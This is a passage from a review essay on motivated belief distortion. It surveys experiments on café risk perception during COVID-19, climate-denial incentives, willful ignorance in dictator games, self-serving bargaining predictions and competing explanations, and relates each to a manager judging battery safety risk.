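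A generous voucher might also have suggested to students that going to cafés was acceptable. Islam gave every student a voucher partly to avoid sending this signal to only one group, and later paid students for guessing how appropriate another student would consider a café visit. The two groups' guesses did not differ significantly. This makes it less likely that the students took the voucher as advice, though appropriateness is not quite the same as danger.

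### Danger to others, memory and information

Islam asked students separately about the danger to themselves and the danger of infecting others. The larger voucher lowered concern about infecting others by 0.28 standard deviations and concern about their own health by only 0.10, which is not statistically significant. Islam suggests that danger to others is harder to judge and so leaves more room for interpretation. The self-image motive would also predict this difference, since a student who goes to a café despite a danger to older relatives has to excuse that choice. But the students were healthy and aged 18 to 30, so they may have had little fear for themselves to begin with.

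In an exploratory analysis, the voucher lowered danger ratings mainly among the more altruistic students. This fits the worked model's prediction about people who care more about a harm, but Islam favors the explanation that altruistic students are more sociable and found it harder to resist a café visit.

In the final survey, Islam gave students a chance to win 500 kronor for correctly recalling their ratings from the first survey. Students with the large voucher recalled ratings that averaged 8% lower than the other group's for overall danger and 10% lower for danger to others, although the two groups had originally given similar ratings. Forgetting their earlier worry would spare students from having to explain to themselves why they changed their minds.

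Ordinary forgetting could produce much the same pattern, because students who could not remember their original ratings may have assumed that they had always thought what they thought now. Students with the small voucher, whose worry had grown, remembered having been more worried than they had been. Their recalled ratings were closer to their current ratings than to their original ones, and Islam found a similar tendency in the large-voucher group. Islam nevertheless regards the large-voucher group's errors as strategic.

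Before the first survey, a random half of the students read about the long-term effects of COVID-19 on young adults and the danger that infected young people pose to older people. These students rated café visits as about 0.2 standard deviations more dangerous than the other students did, and the difference lasted for the two weeks of the study, but they did not visit cafés less often. Islam also did not find that the information reduced the effect of the larger voucher on perceived danger.

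That last finding is easy to overstate. The estimated effect of the larger voucher was 0.26 standard deviations without the information and only 0.04 smaller with it. But the margin of error on this reduction is about 0.28 in either direction, so the data don't rule out that the information removed the effect completely. The information was also about the virus in general, so students could accept all of it and still decide that a particular café was safe.

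### Workers who had to return

Orhun, Cohn and Raymond (2024), in *Motivated Optimism and Workplace Risk*, studied people who faced a danger they had not chosen. In May 2020 they surveyed American employees who were on furlough or working from home and had no choice but to return to their workplaces. They surveyed more than 3,800 people, according to *Workers returning to the office become more optimistic about COVID-19 safety* (2022), an account from the University of Michigan School of Information.

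Workers due to return soon were more optimistic than those with longer to wait about the added risk of infection at work and about how ill an infection would make them. They were also less optimistic about the risk of staying at home. The differences were larger among people with medical conditions and people aged 60 or over.

Employers set the return dates in the study by Orhun and colleagues, so the dates were not randomly assigned. Employers that reopened early may have been in places with fewer infections or may have told their staff about new safety measures, which could have given workers due back soon good reason to think the workplace was safer. These reasons do not easily explain the whole pattern, because a new ventilation system would not make an infection less severe or a worker's home more dangerous.

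The abstract does not mention any payment for accurate answers, but these workers had little to gain by misleading a survey. Somebody else had made the decision, so their optimism could not have been a way to justify their own choice. The anticipatory motive is therefore the more natural explanation, and the larger differences among vulnerable people, who had the most to fear, support it.

Optimism grew as the date came closer, which does not fit the earlier suggestion that this motive should be stronger when an outcome is far off. People may feel little dread when a return is months away, and so have little reason to relieve it until the return is imminent. In Orhun and colleagues' model, the distortion depends on both time and stakes.

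These workers resemble the test rider more than the manager, because they were exposed to the danger and could not prevent it. Their mitigation cost also did not vary, since none of them could refuse to return. The study supports the view that people can become more optimistic about a danger without new evidence, but it provides little evidence about whether a more expensive precaution has this effect.

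### Choosing the milder forecast

*Cognitive Dissonance in the Use of Scientific Estimates* (Peralta and Scott, 2021) comes closer in theory to the question of costly safety measures, but its evidence is more indirect. In its model, people deciding whether to stay at home can rely on either a scientific forecast of deaths or the current number of deaths. Suppose 100 people a day are dying in a state and the forecast is for 60. A resident who wants to go out can tell herself that the experts expect an improvement. If the forecast is for 140, she can tell herself that today's figure is the better guide. If staying at home were no burden and removed the danger entirely, she would find neither figure more comforting and would have no reason to prefer one.

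Peralta and Scott tested this using 2020 location data from millions of American mobile phones. They compared the time people spent at home in each state with current deaths and with the forecasts of the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, which the White House used. The institute revised its forecasts every few days, often abruptly, which helped separate their effect from that of current deaths. Peralta and Scott estimate that people gave about 25% of the weight to the forecasts and 75% to current deaths. People gave a forecast more weight when it was lower relative to current deaths.

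The low overall weight given to forecasts is not necessarily a bias. One revision raised the national forecast by 66% in six days, and people might reasonably discount a forecast that changes so much. Peralta and Scott do not attribute the general neglect of forecasts to biased beliefs alone.

The greater weight on mild forecasts is more suggestive, but nobody in this study stated a belief or was paid for an accurate one. Time at home also depends on lockdown orders, people's jobs and how tired they are of staying in. A resident could believe the worse forecast and still go out because she thought the risk was worth taking. Movement data cannot distinguish these changes in the threshold or the available choices from changes in the estimate. Nothing was randomised, and Peralta and Scott do not compare people who would lose a lot by staying at home with people who would lose little.

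### From these settings to a firm

None of these studies involves a firm that can buy a precaution and carry on with its business. The Berlin investors risked €8 at a time, and a loss-taker could lose at most €6 in a matched round. The investors had no special knowledge of the subject, no colleagues to challenge them and no regulator to review their estimates. The café experiment involved a real danger to health, but each student kept the whole benefit of the voucher, whereas a manager may receive only a small part of what her firm earns from an early launch.

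The effect could be larger or smaller in a firm than in the laboratory. A firm's decision often involves both more serious harm to others and more personal liability for a wrong estimate, and these have opposite effects in the worked model. Laboratory results also vary between studies, and Bosch-Rosa and colleagues describe the earlier experimental literature as mixed.

The size of the Berlin effect also can't be applied directly to the manager's decision. A shift of 4 percentage points could change that decision if she puts the chance of a fault at 12% and her threshold is 10%. But the Berlin investors shifted their estimates when the dots were nearly balanced and success was about as likely as failure. When they saw a clear majority of red dots and put the chance of failure at about 10%, their estimates barely moved. Many safety decisions concern dangers that are both unlikely and poorly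 understood, but in this experiment the evidence was clearest when failure was unlikely.

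## Mixed and null results, and what separates them

Two experiments that gave people a reason to play down climate change or their own emissions found no sign that they did so, although climate change seems a good subject for finding motivated belief distortion. Emissions usually benefit the person who causes them, most of the harm falls on others, and few people know how much they emit. In a survey of 1,128 Americans reported in *Uncertainty about Carbon Impact and the Willingness to Avoid CO2 Emissions* (Pace, Imai and colleagues, 2023), only 6% were highly confident in their guesses about the emissions from common products and activities.

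### Excuses for harming the climate

Pace and colleagues offered 714 EU citizens a virtual product, which was only a picture of a package on a screen. Buying it added £2 to a participant's earnings, minus a price that the researchers set at random at £0.25, £1 or £1.75. Each purchase also reduced the amount the researchers would pay to an organisation that offsets carbon emissions, so it had the same effect on the climate as burning 60 litres of petrol.

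Participants had up to a minute to work out the figure of 60 litres from a grid of 143 numbers, in which the most frequent number gave the emissions. One group read the full instructions first, so they knew that a high number would be unwelcome. The other group saw the grid before learning anything about emissions. Only about half of the people without a motive found the right answer, so the task was hard enough for people to err easily in a convenient direction.

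The group with a motive gave estimates that were 1.9 litres higher on average, the opposite of what a self-serving bias would produce. This difference could easily have arisen by chance. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 4.4 litres lower to 8.2 litres higher. An average understatement of more than about 7% of the true figure is therefore unlikely.

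The random prices also varied the mitigation cost. Someone who declined the product gave up £1.75 at the lowest price and only £0.25 at the highest, so Pace and colleagues expected more distortion at low prices. The motivated group's estimates rose by about 6 litres relative to the other group's for each extra pound on the price. This is in the expected direction, but the margin of error was about 10 litres either way. The experiment is therefore much better evidence against a general bias than against an effect of cost.

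The paper's other experiment, which included 1,505 of its 2,219 participants, tested whether people care less about emissions when the amount is uncertain. Participants could skip a tedious typing task by using a computer code that caused emissions. Half knew that the amount was 4 kg, and the other half knew that it could be 0, 4 or 8 kg, with stated probabilities. In the first group, 68.5% used the code, compared with 69.3% in the second. Because the researchers stated the probabilities, participants had little room to distort them.

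Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024), in *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, recruited 4,000 US adults. Their study was a registered report, meaning the journal accepted the design and planned analysis before they collected data. About 1,600 people took part in the test of beliefs. Half of them could let a $20 donation go to a climate charity or keep the money. The other half could only divide $20 between two climate charities, so they had no selfish choice to excuse.

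Everyone then answered a surprise question about how many in every 100 climate scientists doubt that people are mainly responsible for recent warming. An accurate answer could earn up to $4. Stoetzer and Zimmermann expected people who could keep the donation to exaggerate the number of doubters, and 41% of them did keep it. But the average answer among everyone who could keep it was 33.3, compared with 35.6 in the control group. The difference of 2.2 points was opposite to the prediction, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 points lower to 0.8 points higher.

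The data therefore rule out an average distortion of more than about 0.8 points. This average includes the 59% who left the donation alone. If their beliefs did not change, the 41% who kept the money could still have distorted theirs by up to about 2 points (0.8 ÷ 0.41).

However, the people who left the donation alone may have shifted their answers in the opposite direction. In an exploratory analysis, Stoetzer and Zimmermann found that the chance to keep the money lowered the median answer by 5 points. They suggest that resisting the temptation may have led some participants to state lower figures. If so, the distortion among those who kept the money could be more than 2 points, which the average would not show.

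The study used the remaining participants to test two related predictions. People who could keep the donation were no more likely than a control group to choose a video that played down climate change (49.7% against 51.5%). People who knew about the videos when they made the donation decision kept the money slightly more often than those who did not know about them (44.0% against 41.1%), but this difference could also be due to chance.

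Stoetzer and Zimmermann offer two explanations for their results. People may consider it acceptable to harm the climate, in which case they need no excuse. Alternatively, loyalty to a political group may affect climate beliefs more than self-interest does. Participants could also excuse keeping the $20 without rejecting the scientific consensus, for example by telling themselves that such a small donation would make no difference. The stake was modest, since the researchers paid only one participant in ten, and for only one of two decisions, so the $20 was worth about $1 on average.

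### Errors that did not depend on the stake

Stehr (2022), in *Dodging high impact behavior with motivated beliefs?*, found errors that looked self-serving but did not respond to incentives. In each round, participants could keep $40 or spend some of it on vitamin A supplements for children. In the main comparison, one project cost $4 and paid for 8 doses, while another cost $16 and paid for 32. Participants knew the prices but had to judge the number of doses from a grid of 400 symbols shown for seven seconds, in which every ten pill symbols stood for one dose.

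Someone who wants to give only $4 and still feel generous has a reason to overrate the cheap project and underrate the expensive one. On average, participants did both, estimating about 87 pills when there were 80 and about 287 when there were 320.

If a motive had caused these errors, changing the motive should have changed them. Stehr raised the bonus for an accurate estimate from $2 to $20, varied the price of a project independently of its impact, and asked some people to estimate the number of pills without making a donation decision. None of these changes significantly affected the estimates. The price result matters most here because the price is what a donor gives up to prevent harm. Stehr suggests that imprecise perception may explain the errors, since people who are unsure of a large number tend to guess closer to the middle of the range.

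When participants stated their estimates before deciding on a donation instead of afterwards, the proportion who gave to both projects rose from 15% to 21%. Their estimates stayed the same, so a change in belief does not explain the increase.

A neutral comparison group can also change how a result looks. In *On Self-Serving Strategic Beliefs*, Ging-Jehli, Schneider and Weber (2019) studied whether people think ill of an opponent to justify taking the opponent's money. In their game, two players started with ten chips each. The first player could take any even number of the opponent's chips, and the opponent could then spend each remaining chip to take two back. Taking everything prevented retaliation, so believing the opponent was greedy gave the first player a good excuse to do it.

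Players who took everything expected worse of their opponents. They thought they would have lost 8.2 chips if they had taken nothing, while players who took less thought they would have lost 4.2. But a player who honestly expects a greedy opponent has good reason to take the chips, so this difference is not evidence of bias.

Ging-Jehli and colleagues therefore asked observers who had nothing to gain from the game to make the same predictions as the players, for the same accuracy payment. Players predicted that an opponent who still had all ten chips would take 6.7 on average, observers predicted 6.3, and opponents actually took 5.6. None of these differences was significant. But with only 80 players and 80 observers, the data are compatible with players being up to about 1.8 chips more cynical than observers.

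Di Tella and colleagues reported in 2015 that people become more cynical when they have more to gain from it. In their experiment, an allocator could take tokens from a seller, who could at the same time accept a side payment that made everyone's tokens less valuable. Some allocators could take up to eight tokens and others only two. Sellers did not know which limit applied, so both groups of allocators should have expected the same behaviour from sellers.

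Ging-Jehli and colleagues repeated this experiment and got a similar result. Allocators who could take eight tokens thought that 47% of sellers would accept the side payment, compared with 33% among allocators who could take two. But neutral observers estimated 46%, and 42% of sellers actually accepted. The allocators who could take eight tokens, and so had more to gain from cynicism, were therefore about right, while those who could take two were too charitable.

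Ging-Jehli and colleagues suggest that people like to think well of someone they are sharing with, but do so less when they can take more for themselves. The amount allocators could take affected their beliefs, which suggests a motive, but a large stake did not make them misjudge sellers. Similarly, the Berlin investors' convenient estimates were closer to the truth. Ging-Jehli and colleagues also mention an alternative explanation, that allocators may have found it hard to set aside information sellers lacked.

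### Wishing others well

In *Do People Engage in Motivated Reasoning*, Thaler (2020) reused the design of his political experiment to test whether people distort evidence to believe that the world is good for others. About 1,000 Americans answered questions on topics such as infant mortality, deaths in armed conflict and the survival of children with leukaemia. They then judged whether a message saying that the truth was better or worse than their guess came from a reliable source.

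On average, participants thought good news was 57.7% likely to come from the reliable source and bad news 58.5%. The difference could be due to chance, and the data rule out an effect half as large as the one Thaler had found for politics or for people's own performance. On global poverty, however, people trusted bad news 11 percentage points more than good news. Thaler suggests this may be noise, or that people may like to think many others are worse off than they are. Without that topic, trust in good news was about 2 points higher than trust in bad news, but the difference was still not significant at the 5% level.

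In a separate survey, 69% of respondents said good news about the world would make people happier. Thaler concludes that people don't always distort evidence to reach a pleasant belief, and suggests that they may do so only when the belief affects their self-image. His participants had not made a decision that could harm anyone, so they had nothing to excuse. A manager may hope, for her customers' sake, that the batteries are safe, but Thaler's result gives little reason to think this hope alone would lower her estimate of the risk.

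### Disliked remedies and lost jobs

*Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) found that people may deny a problem when they dislike the proposed remedy. In one experiment, participants read a forecast of global warming and a policy to address it. Republicans were less likely to accept the forecast when the policy was government regulation than when it relied on the free market.

This resembles the claim about mitigation costs, because the remedy changed while the forecast stayed the same. But the cost was mainly ideological, and participants did not have to pay for the policy. The remedy may also have affected how much they trusted the forecast. A Republican who reads a forecast alongside a call for regulation might suspect that the forecast comes from political opponents and give it less weight.

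Campa and Szucs (2026), in *Facing the Hard Truth*, examined how beliefs about climate change shift when a community's economic stake in coal shrinks. They compared 48 US coal-mining counties that lost at least half of their mining jobs between 2012 and 2020 with 36 that did not. In 2012, about half of survey respondents in each group accepted that climate change was a problem requiring action. By 2022, acceptance had risen by 9 to 13 percentage points more in the counties with mass layoffs, depending on the estimation method. Only two of the five estimates were significant at the 5% level.

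Losing a well-paid job could change people's opinions for many reasons, so Campa and Szucs also looked at counties with mass layoffs in manufacturing. Coal layoffs increased acceptance of climate change by 7 to 11 points more than manufacturing layoffs did, and all five estimates were significant. Campa and Szucs found no clear change in party affiliation or in views on abortion and gun control. They also found little sign that the kinds of people living in the counties had changed, which makes it less likely that climate sceptics had moved away.

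Motivated belief distortion would predict a result in this direction, since people who depend less on coal have less reason to deny its harm. But the survey did not separate belief from support for action, because Campa and Szucs counted respondents as believers only if they chose an answer saying that some action should be taken. A former miner might see the same danger from climate change as before, but now support action because he no longer has a mining job to lose.

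Mining also employed only a small part of the population in these counties, so most respondents were probably not miners. Campa and Szucs assume that dependence on coal extends to miners' families and communities.

### Comparing the studies

The table includes the Berlin investment experiment and the Swedish café experiment for comparison.

| Study | Room for interpretation | Stake | Who could be harmed | Payment for accuracy | Outcome |
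|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace and colleagues | Grid of numbers that many misjudged | £0.25 to £1.75 | People affected by climate change | £0.10 | No significant distortion |
| Stoetzer and Zimmermann | Views of climate scientists | $20, with a small chance of payment | People affected by climate change | Up to $4 | No significant distortion |
| Ging-Jehli and colleagues, game with chips | Opponent's intentions | Up to ten chips | The opponent | CHF 4 | Players agreed with neutral observers |
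| Ging-Jehli and colleagues, repeat of Di Tella | Seller's intentions | Two or eight tokens | The seller | CHF 6 | More cynicism with more to gain, but no more than among observers |
| Thaler, good and bad news | Reliability of a source | None | Nobody | Chance of a bonus | No general distortion |
| Stehr | Seven-second view of symbols | $4 or $16 | Children without supplements | $2 or $20 | Errors did not depend on price |
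| Campbell and Kay | Climate forecast | Dislike of a policy | People affected by climate change | None | Less acceptance with a disliked remedy |
| Campa and Szucs | Public debate on climate | Local coal jobs | People affected by climate change | None | More acceptance after layoffs |
| Bosch-Rosa and colleagues | Eight-second view of dots | Share of an €8 investment | Another participant | €2 in some sessions | More optimism when another person bore most of the loss |
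| Islam | Danger of a new disease | 85 kronor | The student and others | None for the danger rating | Lower perceived danger |

Ambiguous evidence may be necessary for distortion, but it is not sufficient, and it does not explain why the studies' results differ. Stehr and the Berlin researchers used almost the same visual task and reached different results, and many participants misread Pace and colleagues' grid without favouring the convenient answer.

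Payment for accuracy does not seem to explain the difference, although most of the null results come from experiments that paid for it, while Campbell and Kay, and Campa and Szucs, relied on unpaid answers. The shift among the Berlin investors was no smaller in the sessions that paid for accuracy, and Thaler found political bias under the same kind of payment that he used in his test of good news. Stehr increased the bonus tenfold, and it made no difference.

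Neither the size of the stake nor the visibility of the victim separates the studies that found distortion from those that did not. The café voucher was worth more than most of the rewards in the null studies, but participants in Thaler's political experiment favoured the convenient answer even though they could gain nothing from it. A visible victim might make people more eager for an excuse, as in Berlin, where one particular participant bore most of the loss. But the player who lost chips in Zurich was just as visible, and the coal study found a shift in beliefs about a harm that spreads across the world.

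Protecting one's self-image explains Thaler's results well, but it doesn't easily explain Stoetzer and Zimmermann's, because their participants could take money from a charity and so should have had a self-image to protect. Another possibility is that people distort a belief only when they lack an easier excuse. The climate experiments fit this idea, because a participant could always say that one small donation or purchase hardly matters. The game with chips doesn't fit it so well, because the obvious excuse was that the opponent would be greedy, and players did not exaggerate how greedy they expected the opponent to be.

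Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Ging-Jehli and colleagues would have reported a self-serving bias if they had compared only allocators who could take many tokens with allocators who could take few, and no bias if they had compared only the first group with neutral observers. The choice of comparison can't explain the null results of Pace and colleagues, Stoetzer and Zimmermann, or Stehr, who all compared people with different incentives.

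Chance alone is unlikely to explain the mixed results if the effect is as large as the café experiment suggests. In that experiment, the larger voucher reduced danger ratings by 0.24 standard deviations relative to the smaller one. The largest average distortion compatible with the data is roughly 0.11 standard deviations in Pace and colleagues' experiment and 0.03 in Stoetzer and Zimmermann's. The effect must either vary between settings or be smaller than the café experiment suggests.

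No single condition in the table therefore explains the results. A combination might, but these studies differ in too many ways to tell which one. A better test would vary the stake, the victim and the payment for accuracy independently within one experiment.

### Publication bias, demand effects and different priors

Researchers are more likely to write up studies that find an effect, and journals are more likely to publish them. This publication bias hides null results and can exaggerate the effects that appear in print. Suppose a stake truly shifts beliefs by 2 points and an experiment's standard error is also 2 points. An estimate has to reach about 4 points to be significant, so if journals publish only significant results, the published effects will be at least about twice the true one.

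Registered reports reduce this problem because the journal commits to publishing before anyone knows the results. Replications also help. Ging-Jehli and colleagues repeated one version of Di Tella and colleagues' experiment with a larger sample from a different country. They found a gap of 14 percentage points between their two groups of allocators, close to the original 16. The Berlin and café papers each report a single experiment, so they offer less protection against an exaggerated estimate.

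Participants may also guess what a researcher expects and act accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. In Thaler's surveys, most respondents expected people to favour news that suited their party (65%) or flattered their performance (56%), but only 36% expected a bias towards good news about others. These expectations match his experimental results, so participants could have produced those results by doing what they thought people normally do.

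Paying participants for accuracy makes false answers cost them money. This is a good safeguard against insincere answers when the payment is large enough to matter, but a less convincing one when it is £0.10. Demand effects could also hide a real bias. Someone who has just taken $20 from a climate charity might suspect that the next question is a test of hypocrisy and answer more carefully than usual. Stoetzer and Zimmermann tried to limit such problems by keeping answers anonymous and asking about climate scientists without warning.

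A more fundamental objection is that ordinary Bayesian updating can look motivated when people start from different priors. People who think a danger is unlikely may reasonably distrust a source that warns of it. Suppose a battery test rig is equally likely to be sound or broken. A sound rig is always right, and a broken one gives a warning half the time, whatever the state of the batteries. The rig gives a warning. A manager who thought there was a 5% chance of a fault would have expected a warning 5% of the time from a sound rig and 50% of the time from a broken one, so she should now put the chance that the rig is sound at about 9% (5 ÷ 55). An engineer who thought a fault was 50% likely should still put the chance that the rig is sound at 50%.

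The manager and the engineer have both followed Bayes' rule, but to an outsider the manager seems to be dismissing the test because it threatens her launch. Many studies that compare how opposing groups react to the same evidence face this problem.

Random assignment is one answer to the objection, because it gives people with and without a stake similar priors on average. But the stake must not itself provide information. Islam therefore had to check whether students took a generous voucher as a sign that visiting cafés was acceptable, and the remedy in Campbell and Kay's experiment is a problem for the same reason.

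Thaler's design accounts for each participant's prior by building every message around their middle guess. The method depends on participants stating that guess accurately. Someone who states a figure lower than he believes has good reason to trust a message saying the truth is higher.

A prior could itself result from earlier motivated reasoning, so Thaler also looked for signs of this. If wishful thinking had pushed people's guesses too high and was still affecting them, they would have trusted messages saying the truth was even higher. Those messages were false, so people would have trusted false messages more than true ones. On the questions about how good the world is for others, they trusted both about equally, at 58.0% and 58.2%.

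## How people avoid, interpret and remember inconvenient evidence

Most participants in the experiments so far received some evidence and stated a belief soon afterwards. A manager with a product to launch has more opportunities to avoid, explain away or forget a warning. She helps decide which tests to run and how to interpret the results, and months may pass before she has to act on them.

Suppose she puts the chance of a battery fault at 10%, and three independent tests would each give a result three times as likely with a fault as without one. Together, these results should raise her estimate to 75%. But she might never order the first test, blame the second result on the rig, and forget the third before she decides. Her estimate would then still be 10%, even if she applied Bayes' rule correctly to everything she had in mind.

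### Declining to look

Willful ignorance means declining easily available information about the harm one's choice may do. Dana, Weber and Kuang studied it with a simple game in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007). One player, the dictator, chooses between options A and B, and the other player has no say. Option A always pays the dictator $1 more, but its effect on the other player depends on which version of the game they are playing.

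| Dictator's choice | Dictator receives | Other player receives if interests conflict | Other player receives if interests agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

When dictators knew that their interests conflicted with the other player's, 74% chose B, giving up $1 so that the other player would gain $4. Another group knew only that the two versions were equally likely. They could click a button to find out which one they were playing, at no charge. About half did not click. Among all the dictators in this group whose interests did conflict with the other player's, only 37% chose B.

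A dictator who has not clicked has good reason to choose A, because the other player will receive $3 on average either way. The other player loses out when a generous dictator doesn't click, because clicking would let the dictator make sure that the other player receives $5, at an average cost to the dictator of only 50 cents. Anyone willing to give up $1 so that the other player gains $4 should therefore want to click.

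Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, considered more mundane reasons why dictators might not click the button. Clicking takes a little effort and delays the dictator's payment, and people tend to judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action. Larson and Capra therefore replaced the button with two folders, only one of which revealed the other player's payments. Dictators had to open one of them, and not even the experimenters could find out what each dictator had done.

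Even so, 53% opened the folder that left them ignorant. When interests conflicted, two of the nine dictators in this group (22%) chose B, compared with seven of the nine (78%) who knew the payments from the start. With so few dictators, the replication adds only a little evidence by itself.

*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) gives a more reliable estimate. This meta-analysis combined 56 treatment effects from variations of this game, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. When participants could choose whether to see the information, 40% avoided it, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when the researchers provided it.

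Some of the 40% were indifferent to the other player rather than looking for an excuse. A dictator who would take the $6 whatever it did to the other player has no use for the information, and in the original experiment 26% of the informed dictators took the $6. The fall in altruistic choices is more informative because it leaves out people who would have been selfish anyway.

Suppose, as a rough approximation, that having the option to stay ignorant changes the choices of only those who use it. Then of the 40 people in every 100 who stay ignorant, about 16 would have been generous if they had known the consequences, and the other 24 would have been selfish anyway.

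Even those 16 may include people who were inattentive or in a hurry. Vu and colleagues describe their evidence as consistent with people seeking excuses to keep a positive self-image, but they do not claim that this motive explains all of the avoidance.

These experiments measure behaviour, not distorted beliefs. A dictator who doesn't click can correctly believe that the two versions are equally likely. Likewise, a manager who doesn't order a test can still have a sound estimate of 10%, although a test might have led her to a better decision.

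Her estimate becomes biased if she later treats the absence of bad news as good news. Suppose a test would detect 80% of faults and never give a false alarm. A clean result should lower her estimate from 10% to about 2%. If she never ran the test but remembers only that nobody found a fault, she may also lower it to 2%, when it should still be 10%.

### Reading the same file from opposite sides

People who do look at the evidence can still interpret it in their own favour. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer gave pairs of participants 27 pages of testimony based on a real Texas case, in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000 after an accident. One participant in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and both knew they had identical material.

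A judge had also read this material and decided how much to award. According to lecture notes by the economist David Autor, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), participants predicted the judge's award before they negotiated, and earned a $1 bonus if they came within $5,000 of it. They then had 30 minutes to settle. Every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 to them, and each side paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without an agreement. If they did not settle in time, the judge's award of $30,560 applied. A participant who misjudged the award could therefore lose the bonus and also waste money on legal fees.

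Plaintiffs nevertheless predicted much larger awards than defendants. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) used the same case again, with students whose course grades depended on the outcome. In the 26 pairs who received no help in correcting the bias, plaintiffs predicted on average $21,783 more than defendants did, a difference of about 70% of the actual award. The gap was smaller when students listed the weaknesses in their own case.

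Pairs who disagreed more about the award were also less likely to settle. Across all 49 pairs in the 1997 experiment, the average gap between the two predictions was $6,562 among those who settled and $41,800 among those who did not. This does not establish that biased predictions prevented settlements, because a stubborn person might both predict an extreme award and refuse to compromise.

The 1995 experiment addressed this problem by varying when participants learned their role. Some knew it before they read the file. Others learned it only just before the negotiation, after they had read the file, predicted the award and judged what would be fair. Pairs who learned their roles late were more likely to settle.

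Participants who did not know their role when they predicted the award could not have favoured their own side, so it is unsurprising that their predictions did not differ systematically. They could still have changed their minds once they learned which side they were on, but the higher settlement rate suggests that they mostly did not. The hypothesis, according to Autor's notes, was that people find it easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made.

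*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes self-serving bias to selective evaluation of information. This is compatible with motivated belief distortion, but also with Mayraz's objection that participants may simply have paid most attention to the arguments they were about to use. A manager who spends a week writing the case for a launch could overrate that case for the same reason.

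### Commissions and risk as excuses

In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues also varied the order of events. Advisers recommended one of two investments to a client and earned a commission for recommending a particular one. Some advisers learned about the commission before they evaluated the investments, and others only afterwards. The commission influenced recommendations more when advisers knew about it from the start.

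Greed alone does not explain this difference, because the commission was the same whether advisers learned of it before or after forming an opinion. Advisers who knew about it early could emphasise whichever features made the better-paying investment look suitable, while those who had already formed an opinion would have had to change it.

However, the two groups could hold the same beliefs about the investments and still give different advice, because advisers may be uncomfortable contradicting a judgement they have already made.

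Some excuses do not require any change in belief. In *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving* (2016), Christine Exley first measured the donation that each participant valued as much as a fixed sum for themselves. She then offered participants choices in which the donation or their own payment was risky, with stated probabilities.

Participants treated a risk to the charity's money much like a risk to their own when they did not have to choose between themselves and the charity. When they had to choose, they became more averse to risk in the donation and less averse to risk in their own payment, and both changes made it easier to justify keeping the money.

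Exley's participants knew the probabilities, so they had little room to distort them, but the weight they gave the risk in their decisions changed. Similarly, a manager might correctly point out that a fix for the batteries has a 5% chance of failing and use this as a reason not to buy it, although she would happily accept a 5% chance of losing her bonus.

This excuse does not appear in every setting. In Pace and colleagues' typing task, participants were about equally willing to cause emissions whether the amount was certain or risky.

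### Choosing between two explanations

When a battery test shows high temperatures, either the packs or the test rig could be at fault. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, working paper, September 2026) examines how people reason about two such competing explanations, and whether they favour the more convenient one. The paper reports an experiment with 193 students at Purdue University.

The students saw two carts, each holding an urn X and an urn Y. Each urn contained 20 balls, and the students could see how many were purple and how many were orange. A die roll determined whether the computer would draw a ball from an X or a Y, and a coin toss determined which cart's urn it would use. The students saw the ball's colour and stated the probability that it had come from an X. The carts acted as competing explanations, because the same colour could suggest X in one cart and Y in the other.

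In half of the 54 rounds, students received 5 tokens whichever urn the computer used. In the other half, they received 25 tokens for an X and 5 for a Y, which made X worth about 13 cents more at 150 tokens to the dollar. In every round, a more accurate answer also gave them a better chance of winning 80 tokens, or about 53 cents. The same nine problems appeared in both halves, and Qiao randomised which half came first.

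In one of these problems, X and Y were equally likely and the urns had the following contents.

| | Cart A | Cart B |
|---|---|---|
| Purple balls in urn X | 70% | 35% |
| Purple balls in urn Y | 25% | 85% |
| Chance of drawing a purple ball | 47.5% | 60% |
| Probability of X after a purple ball | 74% | 29% |

After a purple ball, the correct answer is 49%, an average of 74% and 29% with slightly more weight on cart B because a purple ball was more likely to come from there. Qiao calls people who reason this way Bayesian updaters. Best-fit updaters consider only the cart more likely to have produced the ball, so they answer 29%.

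In Qiao's model, someone who prefers X overstates how well X explains the evidence, by a factor *t* relative to Y. For a Bayesian updater, this multiplies the odds of X by *t*, so a *t* of 1.7 raises the answer from 49% to 62%. For a best-fit updater, the same distortion at first has a similar effect, raising the answer from 29% to 41%. But it also makes cart A seem to fit better, because X contains more purple balls there. Cart A overtakes cart B when

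0.70*t* + 0.25 > 0.35*t* + 0.85

which happens once *t* exceeds about 1.71. The best-fit updater then switches to cart A, and the answer jumps to 83%. Such a person may still feel impartial, having chosen the explanation that seemed to fit the evidence best.

Qiao classified the students by their answers in the rounds where both urns paid the same: 132 were Bayesian updaters, 33 were best-fit updaters and 28 mostly kept to the starting probability. Paying more for X raised the stated probability of X by 1.7 percentage points overall. The increase was 8.4 points among best-fit updaters, who therefore account for most of the overall effect. Among Bayesian updaters it was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

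As in Mayraz's experiment, hedging would have pushed answers in the opposite direction, so it cannot explain the increase.

Some individual answers also fit a switch. In the problem above, seven students gave answers close to those of a best-fit updater when both urns paid the same. When X paid more, six of the seven moved close to the answers that the other cart implied.

The difference between the groups held up in several checks. The extra payment for X could not have affected how the 91 students who started with equal payments were classified, and among them the effect was 6.5 points larger for best-fit updaters than for Bayesian updaters. The sizes of the groups are less certain. When Qiao's classification allowed for some groups giving noisier answers than others, 63 students counted as best-fit updaters, and the effects fell to 4.9 points for them and 0.1 points for Bayesian updaters.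 In an earlier experiment by Aina and Schneider, which showed participants what each explanation implied, the most common approach was to rely on the best-fitting explanation.

The evidence that people switch explanations is weaker. If they do, the effect should be larger when the two carts fit almost equally well, because a slight preference is then enough to make them switch. The estimated effect was larger in those cases, but the difference was not statistically significant. Qiao also asked students only for the probability of X, so the experiment does not directly show which cart they had in mind.

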